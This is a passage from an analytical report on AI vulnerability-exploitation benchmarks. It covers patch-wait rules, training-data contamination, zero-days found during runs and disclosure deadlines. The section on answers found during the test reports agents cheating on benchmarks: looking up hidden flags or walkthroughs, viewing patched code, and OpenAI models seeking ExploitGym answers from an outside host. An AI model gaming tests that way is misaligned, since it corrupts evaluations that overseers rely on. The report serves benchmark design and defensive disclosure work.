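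A negative number means that attacks began before the patch existed, which is possible only because the measure includes zero-days as well as n-days. The measure also covers only flaws that someone attacked. The trend is alarming for defenders, but a benchmark maker can't use it to estimate how long a typical patched flaw goes unattacked, or whether anyone will attack it at all.

The most useful 2026 data on how often disclosed vulnerabilities are attacked are in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. It covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group had seen attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. That was 141 vulnerabilities in eight months,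 compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Attacks on n-days seem to account for most of the increase. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a monthly average of 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025, 8 of them zero-days, and 18 in 2026, 11 of them zero-days. That leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. The numbers are small, but attacks on n-days more than doubled, while those on zero-days rose by roughly a third. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and public PoCs, because this is easier than finding new flaws.

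The 0.23% figure is probably too low for the flaws in a benchmark, so the rarity of attacks on public flaws is weaker support for the makers' inference than it might seem. Google can count only the attacks it observes, and attackers had had just a few weeks to use flaws disclosed in August. More importantly, the figure covers every disclosed flaw, including thousands too minor to interest an attacker, which benchmark makers tend to leave out.

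Critical flaws are attacked much more often than less severe ones. Zero Day Clock gives the share of flaws attacked within 90 days of publication, counting only flaws at least 90 days old. For 2026 so far, that share is 3.98% (about one in 25) for flaws rated critical, 0.74% for those rated high and 0.23% for those rated medium. All of CVE-Bench's flaws are critical, so one in 25 would be a better starting estimate for them than one in 431.

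Zero Day Clock's total for the same eight months is 674 exploited flaws, nearly five times Google's. The Clock combines several catalogues and counts a flaw when a catalogue first lists it, however old the flaw is. Google's 141 includes only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Some of the gap must come from the catalogues' wider coverage, but some probably comes from older flaws that attackers took up late or defenders were slow to notice. A benchmark maker who looked only at the first 90 days would miss these older flaws.

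Of those 674 flaws, 206 were in web publishing software and plugins, 58 in operating systems and 12 in browsers. The web publishing count is another reason for caution with benchmarks like CVE-Bench, where content management systems are the largest group. The low browser count is weaker evidence that browser flaws are safe to package, since one browser flaw can expose a huge number of people.

When attackers do want to use a flaw, they can start within days. In February 2026 BeyondTrust, which makes software for controlling computers remotely, disclosed a serious flaw that an AI research agent had found. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven days. Google chose this case as an example, so it doesn't show the typical delay. But a benchmark that waited 30 days from disclosure would have added the flaw about three weeks after all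 six groups had started using it, too late to help them start, though it might still have helped other attackers.

### Patches that don't fully work

A patch does not always remove the flaw. A developer may block the input in the bug report without repairing the underlying mistake, so a slightly different input still triggers it.

Wang and colleagues found incomplete patches by accident while testing agents on CyberGym. The agents were supposed to produce inputs that crashed only the unpatched version of a program, but 759 of their inputs, across 60 projects, crashed the patched version too. The team compared these crashes with the original ones and examined the closest matches by hand. In 18 cases, from 15 projects, the developers' patch was incomplete. One of the 18 flaws still affected the latest version of its project.

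The team responded by changing the reference version for each of these flaws to the first one that fully fixed it. This corrects the grading, because an agent that found the right flaw would otherwise have crashed both versions and failed the task. The incomplete patches also affect the three-month rule, because the wait should start from the patch that worked. For the flaw in the latest version, the wait hadn't started, and everyone who used the program was still exposed, even with every update installed.

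The eighteen incomplete patches are about 1% of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws, but the true share is probably higher. Nobody was searching for them, so the team could notice one only when an agent produced the right input. The eleven models in the main comparison together reproduced only 27% of the flaws.

A benchmark maker can catch some of these cases by running the original PoC on both the version just after the patch and the latest release, and repeating the test shortly before publication. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 supposedly fixed OSS-Fuzz flaws in roughly this way. But if the PoC fails, that shows only that one input no longer works. The original PoC had failed on the patched version for every flaw in CyberGym, yet the agents found inputs that got around 18 of the patches.

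The old program in a task package contains other flaws, which the patch rule doesn't cover. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview broke into the target in 226 tasks, but in 69 it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Developers may have fixed many of those long ago. But in CyberGym, nine of the flaws that agents hit by accident were still in the latest versions, and nobody had reported them. So a benchmark maker can confirm that the intended flaw has a good patch and still distribute a program with an unpatched flaw that an agent could find.

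### A fix on day 20

Suppose a researcher reports another flaw in the image library on 1 March 2026, and the upstream patch ships on 21 March, which is day 20. The library's next release comes out on 2 April. The main Linux distributors release updated packages by 10 April, and a phone maker sends its update on 25 May. These dates are made up, but the order is typical.

| Rule | Flaw becomes eligible | Who could have the fix by then |
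|---|---|---|
| Upstream patch exists (ExploitGym) | 21 March, day 20 | People who build the library from its newest source code |
| 30 days after the patch | 20 April, day 50 | Also people who use the new release or an updated Linux system |
| Three months after the patch (CyberGym) | 21 June, about day 110 | Also owners of supported phones who installed the May update |

A maker who doesn't wait gets the freshest possible test. A model is very unlikely to have seen the flaw in training, and the result shows what AI can do with a new patch while defenders can still use that information. But almost everyone who uses the library is still exposed on day 20, and nobody has had much time to discover whether the patch is incomplete.

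Waiting until day 50 protects users who update promptly. Until November 2026, Project Zero also allowed 30 days after a fix. But the wait doesn't protect the phone owners in this example, because their update is still five weeks away.

By day 110 the phone owners have had nearly four weeks to install the fix. But the flaw is also three months less fresh, which is a large loss for a benchmark meant to test models on flaws they haven't seen, since there are few such flaws to begin with. Defenders also don't learn how easily AI could exploit the flaw until most of the danger has passed. Even this wait doesn't help people whose phones no longer get updates.

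A benchmark maker who uses public records often couldn't include the flaw on day 20 anyway, because the report may still be private. If Project Zero had found the flaw, it would publish the details on day 90 (30 May) under its current policy. The choice of rule matters most for sources that publish soon after a fix and for makers who learn about flaws privately.

### If attackers can read the patch anyway

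The argument for a short wait is that the patch has already revealed the flaw. Half of the patches in CyberGym change seven lines of code or fewer, so a patch can show very precisely where the flaw is. Silvanovich treats the delay between a patch and an attack as roughly zero, and adds that withholding the details may do harm by giving users a false sense of secrecy. On this view, a benchmark maker who waits three months delays useful research without keeping anything from attackers.

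Good evidence supports this, at least in part. In ExploitBench, agents receive a short description of the flaw and the patch, but no PoC. Claude Mythos Preview still ran code of its choice with 18 of the 41 flaws, on standard versions of V8 with the usual defences on. In May 2026, publicly available models did so with only one flaw, so few attackers could have done the same at that time. By November, Google and Mandiant had found an attack system that exploited already patched flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

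An attacker who has the patch still has work to do, and can gain a lot from a task package that includes a tested PoC. KEX-bench tests this fairly directly. Its agents always receive the description and the patch, and in half of the runs they also get a PoC. Jang and colleagues report that the PoC raised the overall success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. The best agent went from 15 of the 45 tasks to 31. The overall rates come from many agents attempting the same 45 tasks, so they are less precise than they look, but the effect is large.

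The value of the test environment is harder to judge because neither ExploitBench nor KEX-bench tested agents without a working one. ExploitBench gave its agents ready-made copies of V8 from before and after each patch, along with debugging tools, so their success doesn't show what they could have done with the patch alone.

The environment probably saves an attacker the least work when the flaw is newest. Just after a patch, most people are often still running the vulnerable version, and anyone can download it. Rebuilding it becomes difficult later, as the other software it needs changes or disappears. Lee and Brumley pinned every component in their environments to a set date for this reason. The environment therefore saves an attacker more work as the flaw ages, but the number of exposed machines usually falls over the same period.

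A PoC can be most useful in the first weeks, when many machines are exposed and there may be no public one to copy. So I expect a wait to matter more for a package with a PoC than for one with only a description and the old code.

Many of the PoCs in ExploitGym were already public, but ExploitGym used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones for flaws that people had found without fuzzing. Requiring only an upstream patch looks too weak for tasks with new PoCs, because these could give an attacker something that isn't already public.

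The makers' rules set a date for including a flaw, but outsiders gain nothing from a package until someone releases it. A maker could run the image library task privately on day 20, while the flaw is still new, and withhold the package until day 110 or later. Until then, other researchers would have to accept the score without checking it.

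## Setting disclosure dates against a model's training data

Waiting longer after the patch makes a task package safer to publish, but also gives AI companies more time to collect the flaw's record, patch and write-ups as training data.

To avoid testing a model on flaws it saw in training, without putting unpatched systems at risk, a benchmark maker needs flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff but whose patches have been out long enough for users to install them. Some models have training cutoffs too recent for any flaw to meet both conditions.

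### How many flaws are new enough and old enough

Suppose a benchmark maker tests a model on 1 December 2026. The model's training cutoff is 1 June 2026, and the maker waits three months after a patch before using a flaw, as CyberGym did. Only flaws disclosed after 1 June and patched before 1 September qualify. A flaw in the image library that was patched on 2 July and disclosed on 10 July would qualify. If it had been patched on 20 September, it would be too recent to use safely. The model's training data might describe the flaw if it had been disclosed in April.

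A training cutoff in the first half of 2026 is realistic. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, lists developers' published cutoffs, including June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

CyberGym gives a rough idea of how many tasks the window would hold. It added 139 flaws from August 2024 to 21 April 2025, or about 16 a month after filtering. The table applies that rate to a test on 1 December 2026.

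| Training cutoff | Tasks with a three-month wait | Tasks with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | 96 (six months of flaws) | 144 |
| 1 June 2026 | 48 (three months) | 96 |
| 1 July 2026 | 32 (two months) | 80 |
| 1 August 2026 | 16 (one month) | 64 |
| 1 September 2026 | 0 | 48 |

The window of qualifying disclosure dates is the time from the model's training cutoff to the test, minus the time the benchmark maker waits after disclosure before using a vulnerability. If a company releases a model three months after its cutoff, a benchmark maker who waits three months has no qualifying tasks on release day, when people most want the results.

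The rate of 16 a month comes from one source in an earlier period. Disclosures have risen sharply since then, so a benchmark maker who used several databases could probably find more. But the table's figures rest on the overly generous assumption that every flaw disclosed in the window is also patched before the window closes.

### Which dates to compare

Training cutoffs can be less exact than they appear in the table, because some developers name only a month. For those models, Jang and colleagues left out any flaws from the cutoff month when sorting KEX-bench by date.

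Companies also train models in stages, and the later stages can use newer data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose main training data ends in September 2025 but whose later training data runs to May 2026. A benchmark maker who used the September date would count flaws disclosed in the next eight months as new, even though the model might have seen them.

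The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, though *BioStudyBench* lists one for a model from each of the first three. A benchmark's maker has to check the exact model, and asking the model itself doesn't work. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, asked a DeepSeek model for its cutoff several times and got July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. It used published dates instead and added 30 days to the latest one as a buffer.

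A flaw can have several dates. A maintainer might publish a patch on 20 May and a CVE record on 10 June. Going by the CVE record, the flaw is new to a model with a 1 June cutoff, even though the patch could be in the training data. CyberGym used the disclosure date, and Jang and colleagues used the date of the CVE record. The patch date is usually safer if the patch became public first. Even the earliest public date can be too late, because an AI company may have had private access to the material before then, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

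### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If models were mostly repeating answers from training, they would do worse on flaws disclosed after their cutoffs. Wang and colleagues tested this on CyberGym in 2025 with four models, each with more than 50 newer flaws to attempt.

| Model | Disclosed before the cutoff | Disclosed after the cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
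| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the cutoff made no difference. All four p-values were above 0.1, and a second statistical test gave the same result. Three of the models did slightly better on the newer flaws. Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had no strong effect. They added that reproducing a flaw takes a long chain of reasoning that nobody has published, so a model can't simply retrieve it.

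This is decent evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one, because there were so few newer flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 11 of 88 attempts, which gives a standard error of √(0.125 × 0.875 / 88), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. The model's true success rate on newer flaws could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. If it were 6%, the model would be only half as good on flaws it couldn't have seen, and the test would probably have missed the difference.

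GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of the 142 newer flaws, compared with the 14 or so expected from its earlier rate. The difference might be due to chance, or it might be a real drop of 4 points, which is large for a model that scores under 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 8%, CyberGym would need more than 600 newer flaws. At 16 new flaws a month, collecting that many would take over three years.

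*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) later tested whether agents with no internet access could reproduce 100 Linux kernel flaws from their patches. The flaws came from kernelCTF, and a model could have learned much more from its public exploits and write-ups than from a CVE record alone. The stronger of two configurations succeeded on 34 of the 58 flaws patched before the model's cutoff (59%) and 22 of the 42 patched after it (52%). The weaker one succeeded on 28 of 58 (48%) and 19 of 42 (45%).

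Neither drop was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that success did not depend on the cutoff. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. But the result makes it unlikely that the agents were mostly copying from their training data, since their success rate on newer flaws should then have fallen sharply, and it stayed around half.

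Other benchmarks have even fewer new flaws. Only one to three of KEX-bench's 40 CVEs were disclosed after the documented cutoff of any model tested, and most of the resulting tasks were on Windows, where agents did worse anyway. Jang and colleagues sensibly declined to report separate rates for before and after the cutoff. For *Revelio* (2026), a system that searches code for memory flaws, the researchers built a test set only from CVEs disclosed after the release of the two newest models they were concerned about. Using release dates avoids the uncertainty over cutoffs, but the set has just ten flaws, so each one moves the score by 10 points.

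Even a large before-and-after test would be weakened by comparing different flaws. If years of fuzzing have already caught the easy ones, newer flaws might be harder, and the resulting drop in score would look like contamination. Newer flaws might also be easier, which would hide any contamination. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, describes one study in which models did better on flaws from after the cutoff, and attributes this to differences between the old and new records. *Patch-to-PoC* handles the problem better than CyberGym because its researchers checked that both groups had similar shares of the main flaw types and of flaws that depend on exact timing (24% in each), though they couldn't check for every difference that might matter.

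### Testing the same flaws with the names removed

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Discovery or Memorization?* by giving agents the same flaws twice, once with the software's identity hidden and once with it visible.

The AnonVul benchmark contains 132 flaws in open-source applications, disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. All are *business-logic* flaws, in which the program does something that would normally be legitimate but that breaks one of its own rules, such as letting one user act with another's permissions. The agents have to find each flaw without a description of it. They always have access to the running application, and in half of the runs they can also read its source code.

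The team removed or changed product names, version numbers and other details that could identify the software, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows that an agent needs to understand the rules. They then replayed a reference PoC to confirm that the flaw was still there and that the patched version still blocked it.

The team chose 20 flaws with mixed results in the main experiment. Six agent systems attempted each flaw with and without source code, making 240 runs with the software's identity hidden and 240 with the product, package and version names restored. Agents found the flaw in 51 runs (21.25%) when the identity was hidden and in 98 (40.83%) when the names were restored. Restoring the names turned 64 failures into successes and 17 successes into failures.

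This effect is much larger than any in the CyberGym test, and the choice of flaws probably didn't create it. The 20 flaws had a higher success rate than the benchmark as a whole (14.58%), so chance alone would more likely have lowered the rate on a second attempt. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 240 runs cover only 20 flaws.

It is less clear what the gap means, because a name can lead a model to recall either a published flaw, which is contamination, or how the software works, which is ordinary expertise that a human attacker would also have. Yang and colleagues read the agents' logs and found prior knowledge in 31.3% of the runs with names visible. In 24.2%, the agent referred to particular vulnerabilities or to suspected weaknesses of that product. This knowledge sometimes helped. For Copyparty, a file-sharing server, successes rose from 2 of 12 runs to all 12, and one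 agent recalled a feature specific to the product before finding the flaw. It could also mislead, as when an agent testing Gitea, which hosts code, recalled several old Gitea CVEs and spent the whole run pursuing them instead of the real flaw.

So the 20-point gap is better read as a rough upper limit on how much contamination helped in these runs than as a measure of it. The experiment would be sharper if it separated flaws disclosed before each model's training cutoff from those disclosed after it. If names helped just as much with the later flaws, most of the gain would come from expertise.

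The results are consistent with CyberGym's. CyberGym's agents know which project they are working on and have a description of the flaw, so they have less to recognise. Agents on AnonVul start with almost nothing, so a name narrows their search a great deal.

Hiding names could also ease the conflict between keeping tasks fresh and keeping them safe, because a benchmark maker could use older flaws that most people have patched and still make them harder to recognise. But this takes a lot of work for each task, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some clues may remain. It would also be hard for the Linux kernel or V8, since a model that has read the code many times would probably recognise it under any name.

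How important it is to use flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff depends on what the score is for. A test of whether the model can find new flaws has to rule out recall from training data. That isn't necessary when testing whether it can break into servers that nobody has updated since 2024, because a remembered attack works just as well on them. Old flaws are good tests for that purpose, and they are also safer.

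### Answers found during the test

A model that never saw an answer in training may still find it online during the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls either kind of leak "solution contamination" when it improperly reveals a task's solution. CAISI searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs, for example by looking up the hidden string or a walkthrough. GPT-5 cheated three times and o3 once, and CAISI found no cases among the other models. On a coding benchmark, agents had looked at newer versions of the code, where the developers had already fixed the problem.

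These numbers are small, and they are minimums. The temptation may be greater with real vulnerabilities, because the CVE number or description is often enough to find a patch, and sometimes an exploit.

The obvious defence is to limit internet access. Jang and colleagues disabled web search, and ExploitGym blocked nearly all outside connections, partly to stop agents from searching for solutions. Fortune (2026) reported that during a test in July 2026, OpenAI models sought ExploitGym's answers from an outside host. Benchmark makers therefore need to confirm that the limits held during each run, rather than assume so from the test's setup.

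ExploitGym also relies on its AI judge to catch copied exploits. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. But the experts judged whether each exploit used the intended flaw, not whether the agent had copied it, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the judges catch copying.

Copying from the internet should be fairly easy to spot, because the log shows the agent opening the page. Copying from training data leaves no such record, so the judge has to notice that the agent's code resembles something already published. Wang and colleagues point out that most of ExploitGym's flaws have no widely available exploit, which limits how much there is to copy. One of their examples also shows that agents can succeed without remembering an answer. GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that was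 first reported in October 2025, after its training cutoff, though only with several of V8's usual defences switched off.

A task can also be designed so that an old answer no longer works. In KEX-bench, the checker picks new target values for every run, so an exploit written for a fixed target fails unless the agent adapts it. This makes copying less useful but doesn't rule it out, because the agent could still use a public exploit to learn where the flaw is and how to reach it.

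The task package itself may also contain the answers. *Revelio* removed existing PoCs, sample inputs and development files from its test environments before running the agents, because any of these could have revealed the solution.

### Refreshed and private task sets

A new set of tasks doesn't stay fresh, because companies can train later models on it once the maker releases it. The maker can keep collecting new flaws and decide separately for each model which ones count. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a set of vulnerabilities in Java programs, includes a tool that divides the test flaws into those published up to a given model's cutoff and those published later. The tool only compares dates, so it takes under two minutes. Collecting the flaws takes much more work, especially when each needs a reference exploit.

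Benchmark makers can also keep their tasks private. NIST suggests a milder version, in which makers share solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data and away from models during tests. Both measures protect only what the makers have written. If a task uses a public CVE, the CVE's record, its patch and perhaps an exploit are online even if the task package is not. A private set built from 2023 flaws therefore has nearly the same contamination problem as a public one. Only flaws that have never been public avoid this problem, and using them raises harder disclosure questions.

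Keeping tasks private is more useful for new flaws, which a benchmark's maker can test models on immediately and publish later. In the example with the 1 June cutoff, a maker who kept the tasks private could use flaws patched as recently as the end of November. That would double the pool from about 48 tasks to 96 and cut the margin of error on a score of 12.5% from about 9 points to 7. The tasks could still leak because testing a model on a company's servers means sending them to that company, and the maker has to trust it not to train on them.

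Refreshing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new model scores 30% on December's tasks and the previous one scored 20% on June's, the new model may be better or December's flaws may be easier to exploit. Running the previous model on December's tasks would help separate these explanations, as long as its developer still offers it.

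## Reporting new vulnerabilities found while running a benchmark

Even when a benchmark uses only public, patched vulnerabilities, agents can find unpublished ones as they work. Whoever runs the test then has to handle each new flaw as any other finder of a zero-day would.

### Why tests on known flaws turn up new ones

An agent told to exploit one flaw in an old copy of the image library may find another that is easier to use. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used a flaw other than the assigned one in 90 of its 210 captures of the hidden string, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 69 of 226. Wang and colleagues read the logs and found that the agent had usually noticed a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the rest of the program, by reading the source code or occasionally by fuzzing.

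The count of 159 captures overstates the number of zero-days. Developers may have since fixed many of the flaws, some may have appeared in the agents' training data, and the two models may have used the same flaw on the same task. Wang and colleagues promised to report any new flaws privately but gave no count of them.

To sort the new flaws from the old, the finder first has to test each one on the latest version of the program. A simple proof of concept (PoC) is more reliable for this than a working exploit, which can fail when unrelated code changes even though the flaw is still there. If the PoC still crashes the latest version, the finder can search public records for the flaw, but only the maintainer knows whether someone has already reported it privately.

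An old flaw can look like a new discovery. In MobileCyBench, one agent broke into a July 2022 version of ownCloud, a file-sharing server. The flaw it exploited had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the training cutoff of the agent's model. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their count of new flaws.

### How many the benchmarks have found

CyberGym's checker usually marks an input that triggers a zero-day as a failure, because the input crashes the patched version of the program as well as the old one. Anyone who runs the benchmark and looks only at the score won't notice that the agent has found a new vulnerability.

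Wang and colleagues re-examined these failures and found that 35 of the 759 inputs that crashed a patched version also crashed the latest one. They traced the causes by hand, removed duplicates, and were left with nine distinct zero-days. These had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, even though OSS-Fuzz tests these projects continuously.

The team then deliberately searched for new flaws by giving agents the latest code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and asking them to find one.

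| | Accidental finds | Search with GPT-4.1 | Search with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the latest version | 35 | 16 | 56 |
| Distinct zero-days | 9 | 7 | 22 |

One model found 7 flaws and the other found 22, including four that both found, so the search added 25 flaws for a total of 34. When the paper appeared, maintainers had patched 10 of the 34, and four had CVE records.

The paper's introduction lists the accidental finds as 10 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches instead of 9 and 18. Both pairs add up to 27, so the team probably moved one flaw from one group to the other. A flaw that remains in the latest version because of an incomplete patch could reasonably go in either group, and the maintainer needs to hear about it either way.

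CyberGym's results also allow a rough guess about ExploitGym. About 5% of the 759 inputs still crashed current software. At the same rate, about seven of ExploitGym's 159 captures would involve a flaw that still exists, before removing duplicates. The real number could easily be higher, because ExploitGym's agents were much better and some of its programs were newer.

MobileCyBench reports 23 new flaws, some found while building the benchmark and others while running it. Maintainers have confirmed 12 of them, and six have CVE records. In one case, an agent found that any app on a phone could send a false location to Home Assistant, which controls household devices. If the owner had set the front door to unlock when they arrived home, an attacker could have used the flaw to unlock it. The developers have fixed this flaw.

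Running CyberGym again today would probably reveal more new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from solving under 20% of the benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic and the developers of the Kimi and GLM models all use CyberGym to test new models. Each of them could find the same unreported flaws, but they would have to examine more than the benchmark score to notice.

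### From a crash to a public report

The finder first has to confirm that the flaw exists in software people use. Benchmark makers change programs to make them testable, for example by switching off defences, and these changes can introduce new flaws. Zhang and colleagues excluded any flaw that came only from their test setup. A person should also check what the agent claims. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before the company reports it.

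Removing duplicates saves maintainers a lot of reading. In CyberGym's deliberate search, 72 crashes came from 25 flaws, so reporting every crash would have meant nearly three reports per flaw on average. Even a large company can miss duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its published totals fell in November because many findings it had already reported duplicated others.

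People who find a flaw can't always tell whether someone has already reported it, because other people's reports are private. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a flaw as confirmed if the maintainer says it is real, even if someone else reported it first, and they don't claim to have been the first to find any of the 12 flaws.

The report should go through a private channel. OpenAI prefers a vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting, and by default avoids public bug trackers. Its reports typically list the affected versions, the flaw's effect, and steps to reproduce it. Where it can, OpenAI also includes a ready-made environment in which the maintainer can see the flaw. Benchmark makers are well placed to supply one because they have already built one for the test.

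A team with many findings in one project should agree on a reporting pace with the maintainers before sending them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to contacting a project before sending it a large batch and trying to settle on a rate the maintainer can sustain. Flaws already under attack are exempt because delaying those reports would leave users at risk.

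After reporting a flaw, the finder withholds the proof of concept (PoC), but benchmarks differ on how long. CyberGym and ExploitGym both promise to withhold PoCs for new flaws until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. MobileCyBench sets no date. It withholds all the agents' exploits and logs, describes only the flaws that are already public, and plans to add working examples of the others as fixes ship. Having no deadline protects users when maintainers are slow to fix a flaw, but it puts no pressure on those maintainers.

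### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to publish

OpenAI sets no deadline for the last step, publication, and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. Anthropic publishes after a fixed period, which it is about to shorten sharply.

| | OpenAI, policy of September 2025 | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or the patch if earlier |
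| Full technical details | No set time | Generally 30 days after a patch |
| Extension | No deadline to extend | 14 days on request, if a fix is on the way |
| No reply from the maintainer | May publish, or tell a coordinator or government body | Aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
| Attacks under way | May publish | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Anthropic's disclosure deadline for vulnerabilities reported before 2027 is 90 days, regardless of severity. Before 2027, it also waits 45 days after a patch before giving full details, and 30 days for a reply before involving a coordinator. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the new 30-day deadline gives maintainers two thirds less time to fix a serious flaw.

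Suppose someone at Anthropic reports a serious flaw in the image library on 1 February 2027. If no patch appears, the company would aim to publish on 3 March, or on 17 March with an extension. Under the old rule, it would have aimed to publish on 2 May. If the maintainer releases a patch on 21 February, Anthropic could share some details immediately but would generally withhold full technical details until 23 March.

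Rating the flaw medium instead of high would extend the deadline by 15 days, to 18 March. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree. This is sensible because maintainers know best how people use their software, but it gives an overworked maintainer a reason to understate the danger.

Under CyberGym's promise, its makers could release the PoC for the same flaw on 21 February, the day of the patch, when few users would have installed it. Without a patch, they would wait until 2 May. Compared with Anthropic's new rule, this gives maintainers more time to fix a flaw before the PoC is released, but gives users less time to install the fix.

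OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more vulnerabilities. OpenAI predicted in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly, so it chose open-ended timelines. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines 17 months later, it cited the growing chance that others will find the same flaw, and added that models now help to write fixes.

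Flaws may take longer to fix and also stay secret for less time, in which case any disclosure deadline will hurt somebody. The case for a short deadline depends on how often other people find the same flaw and whether maintainers can work faster.

Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. The benchmarks offer some evidence. In CyberGym's search, GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 had found. In MobileCyBench, of the 19 flaws that the team could match to an agent's attack, 12 were found by at least two of the five agents. The agents all worked on the same programs with the same instructions, so strangers choosing their own targets should overlap less. But the agents' overlap is large enough to make Anthropic's concern believable, particularly for popular software that many people are searching at once.

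The concern is stronger still for flaws found through a public benchmark, because everyone who runs it tests the same programs. A flaw that one company's model finds by accident while running CyberGym may soon turn up in another company's logs. Benchmark makers who promise 90 days of secrecy rely on every other user of the benchmark to keep the flaws secret too.

Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero is moving to 30 days. This comes a year after Anthropic's move to 30 days for serious flaws.

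When a company helps test a model on an outside benchmark, two disclosure policies can apply to the same flaw. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests for ExploitGym, which had promised to wait up to 90 days before publishing vulnerabilities. If a similar test in 2027 found a serious zero-day, Anthropic's deadline would be 30 days. The partners should agree on one deadline before testing starts, because once either of them publishes a flaw, the other can no longer protect users by withholding it.

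A model's terms of access can also restrict who finders may tell about a vulnerability. Anthropic at first required the organisations testing Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defenders, to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that they could share findings with maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Some participants had wanted the secrecy, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. Lawmakers and others had objected that the secrecy could disadvantage smaller organisations.

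### The queue of unfixed reports

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows its findings from discovery to patch. These were the totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without it | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
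| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck in its reporting. The firms have reviewed about one candidate in six, and finding candidates is much faster than checking them. In early October, Anthropic counted over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. If those counts are comparable with November's, the number of candidates grew by nearly 9,000 in about a month, while reviewers checked only a few hundred.

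Hiring more reviewers would mostly move the backlog to the maintainers, who had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws (about 12%). The rest can't all be counted as failures to patch, because some reports were only days old, some of those sent without outside review may be wrong, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by June, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known fix in November, at least four months later. Removing duplicates and mistakes would lower this figure somewhat, but 30 days would probably still be too short for many fixes.

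Anthropic's dashboard therefore does not fit well with the company's argument for its new deadline. Anthropic argues that fixes no longer move at human speed, but most of its own reports have not yet led to a fix. The risk that someone else will find the same vulnerability is a better argument, since it applies whether or not the maintainer is ready.

Anthropic is only one source of reports. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected figures from organisations that receive them. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, received more than twice as many reports in late May as in February. At Bugcrowd, a competitor, the queue of unchecked reports grew by 334% in three weeks, and the company introduced rules for reports written by AI. In the spring, a bounty programme for widely used internet software stopped taking submissions, and Nextcloud, whose chat app is in MobileCyBench, stopped paying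 bounties.

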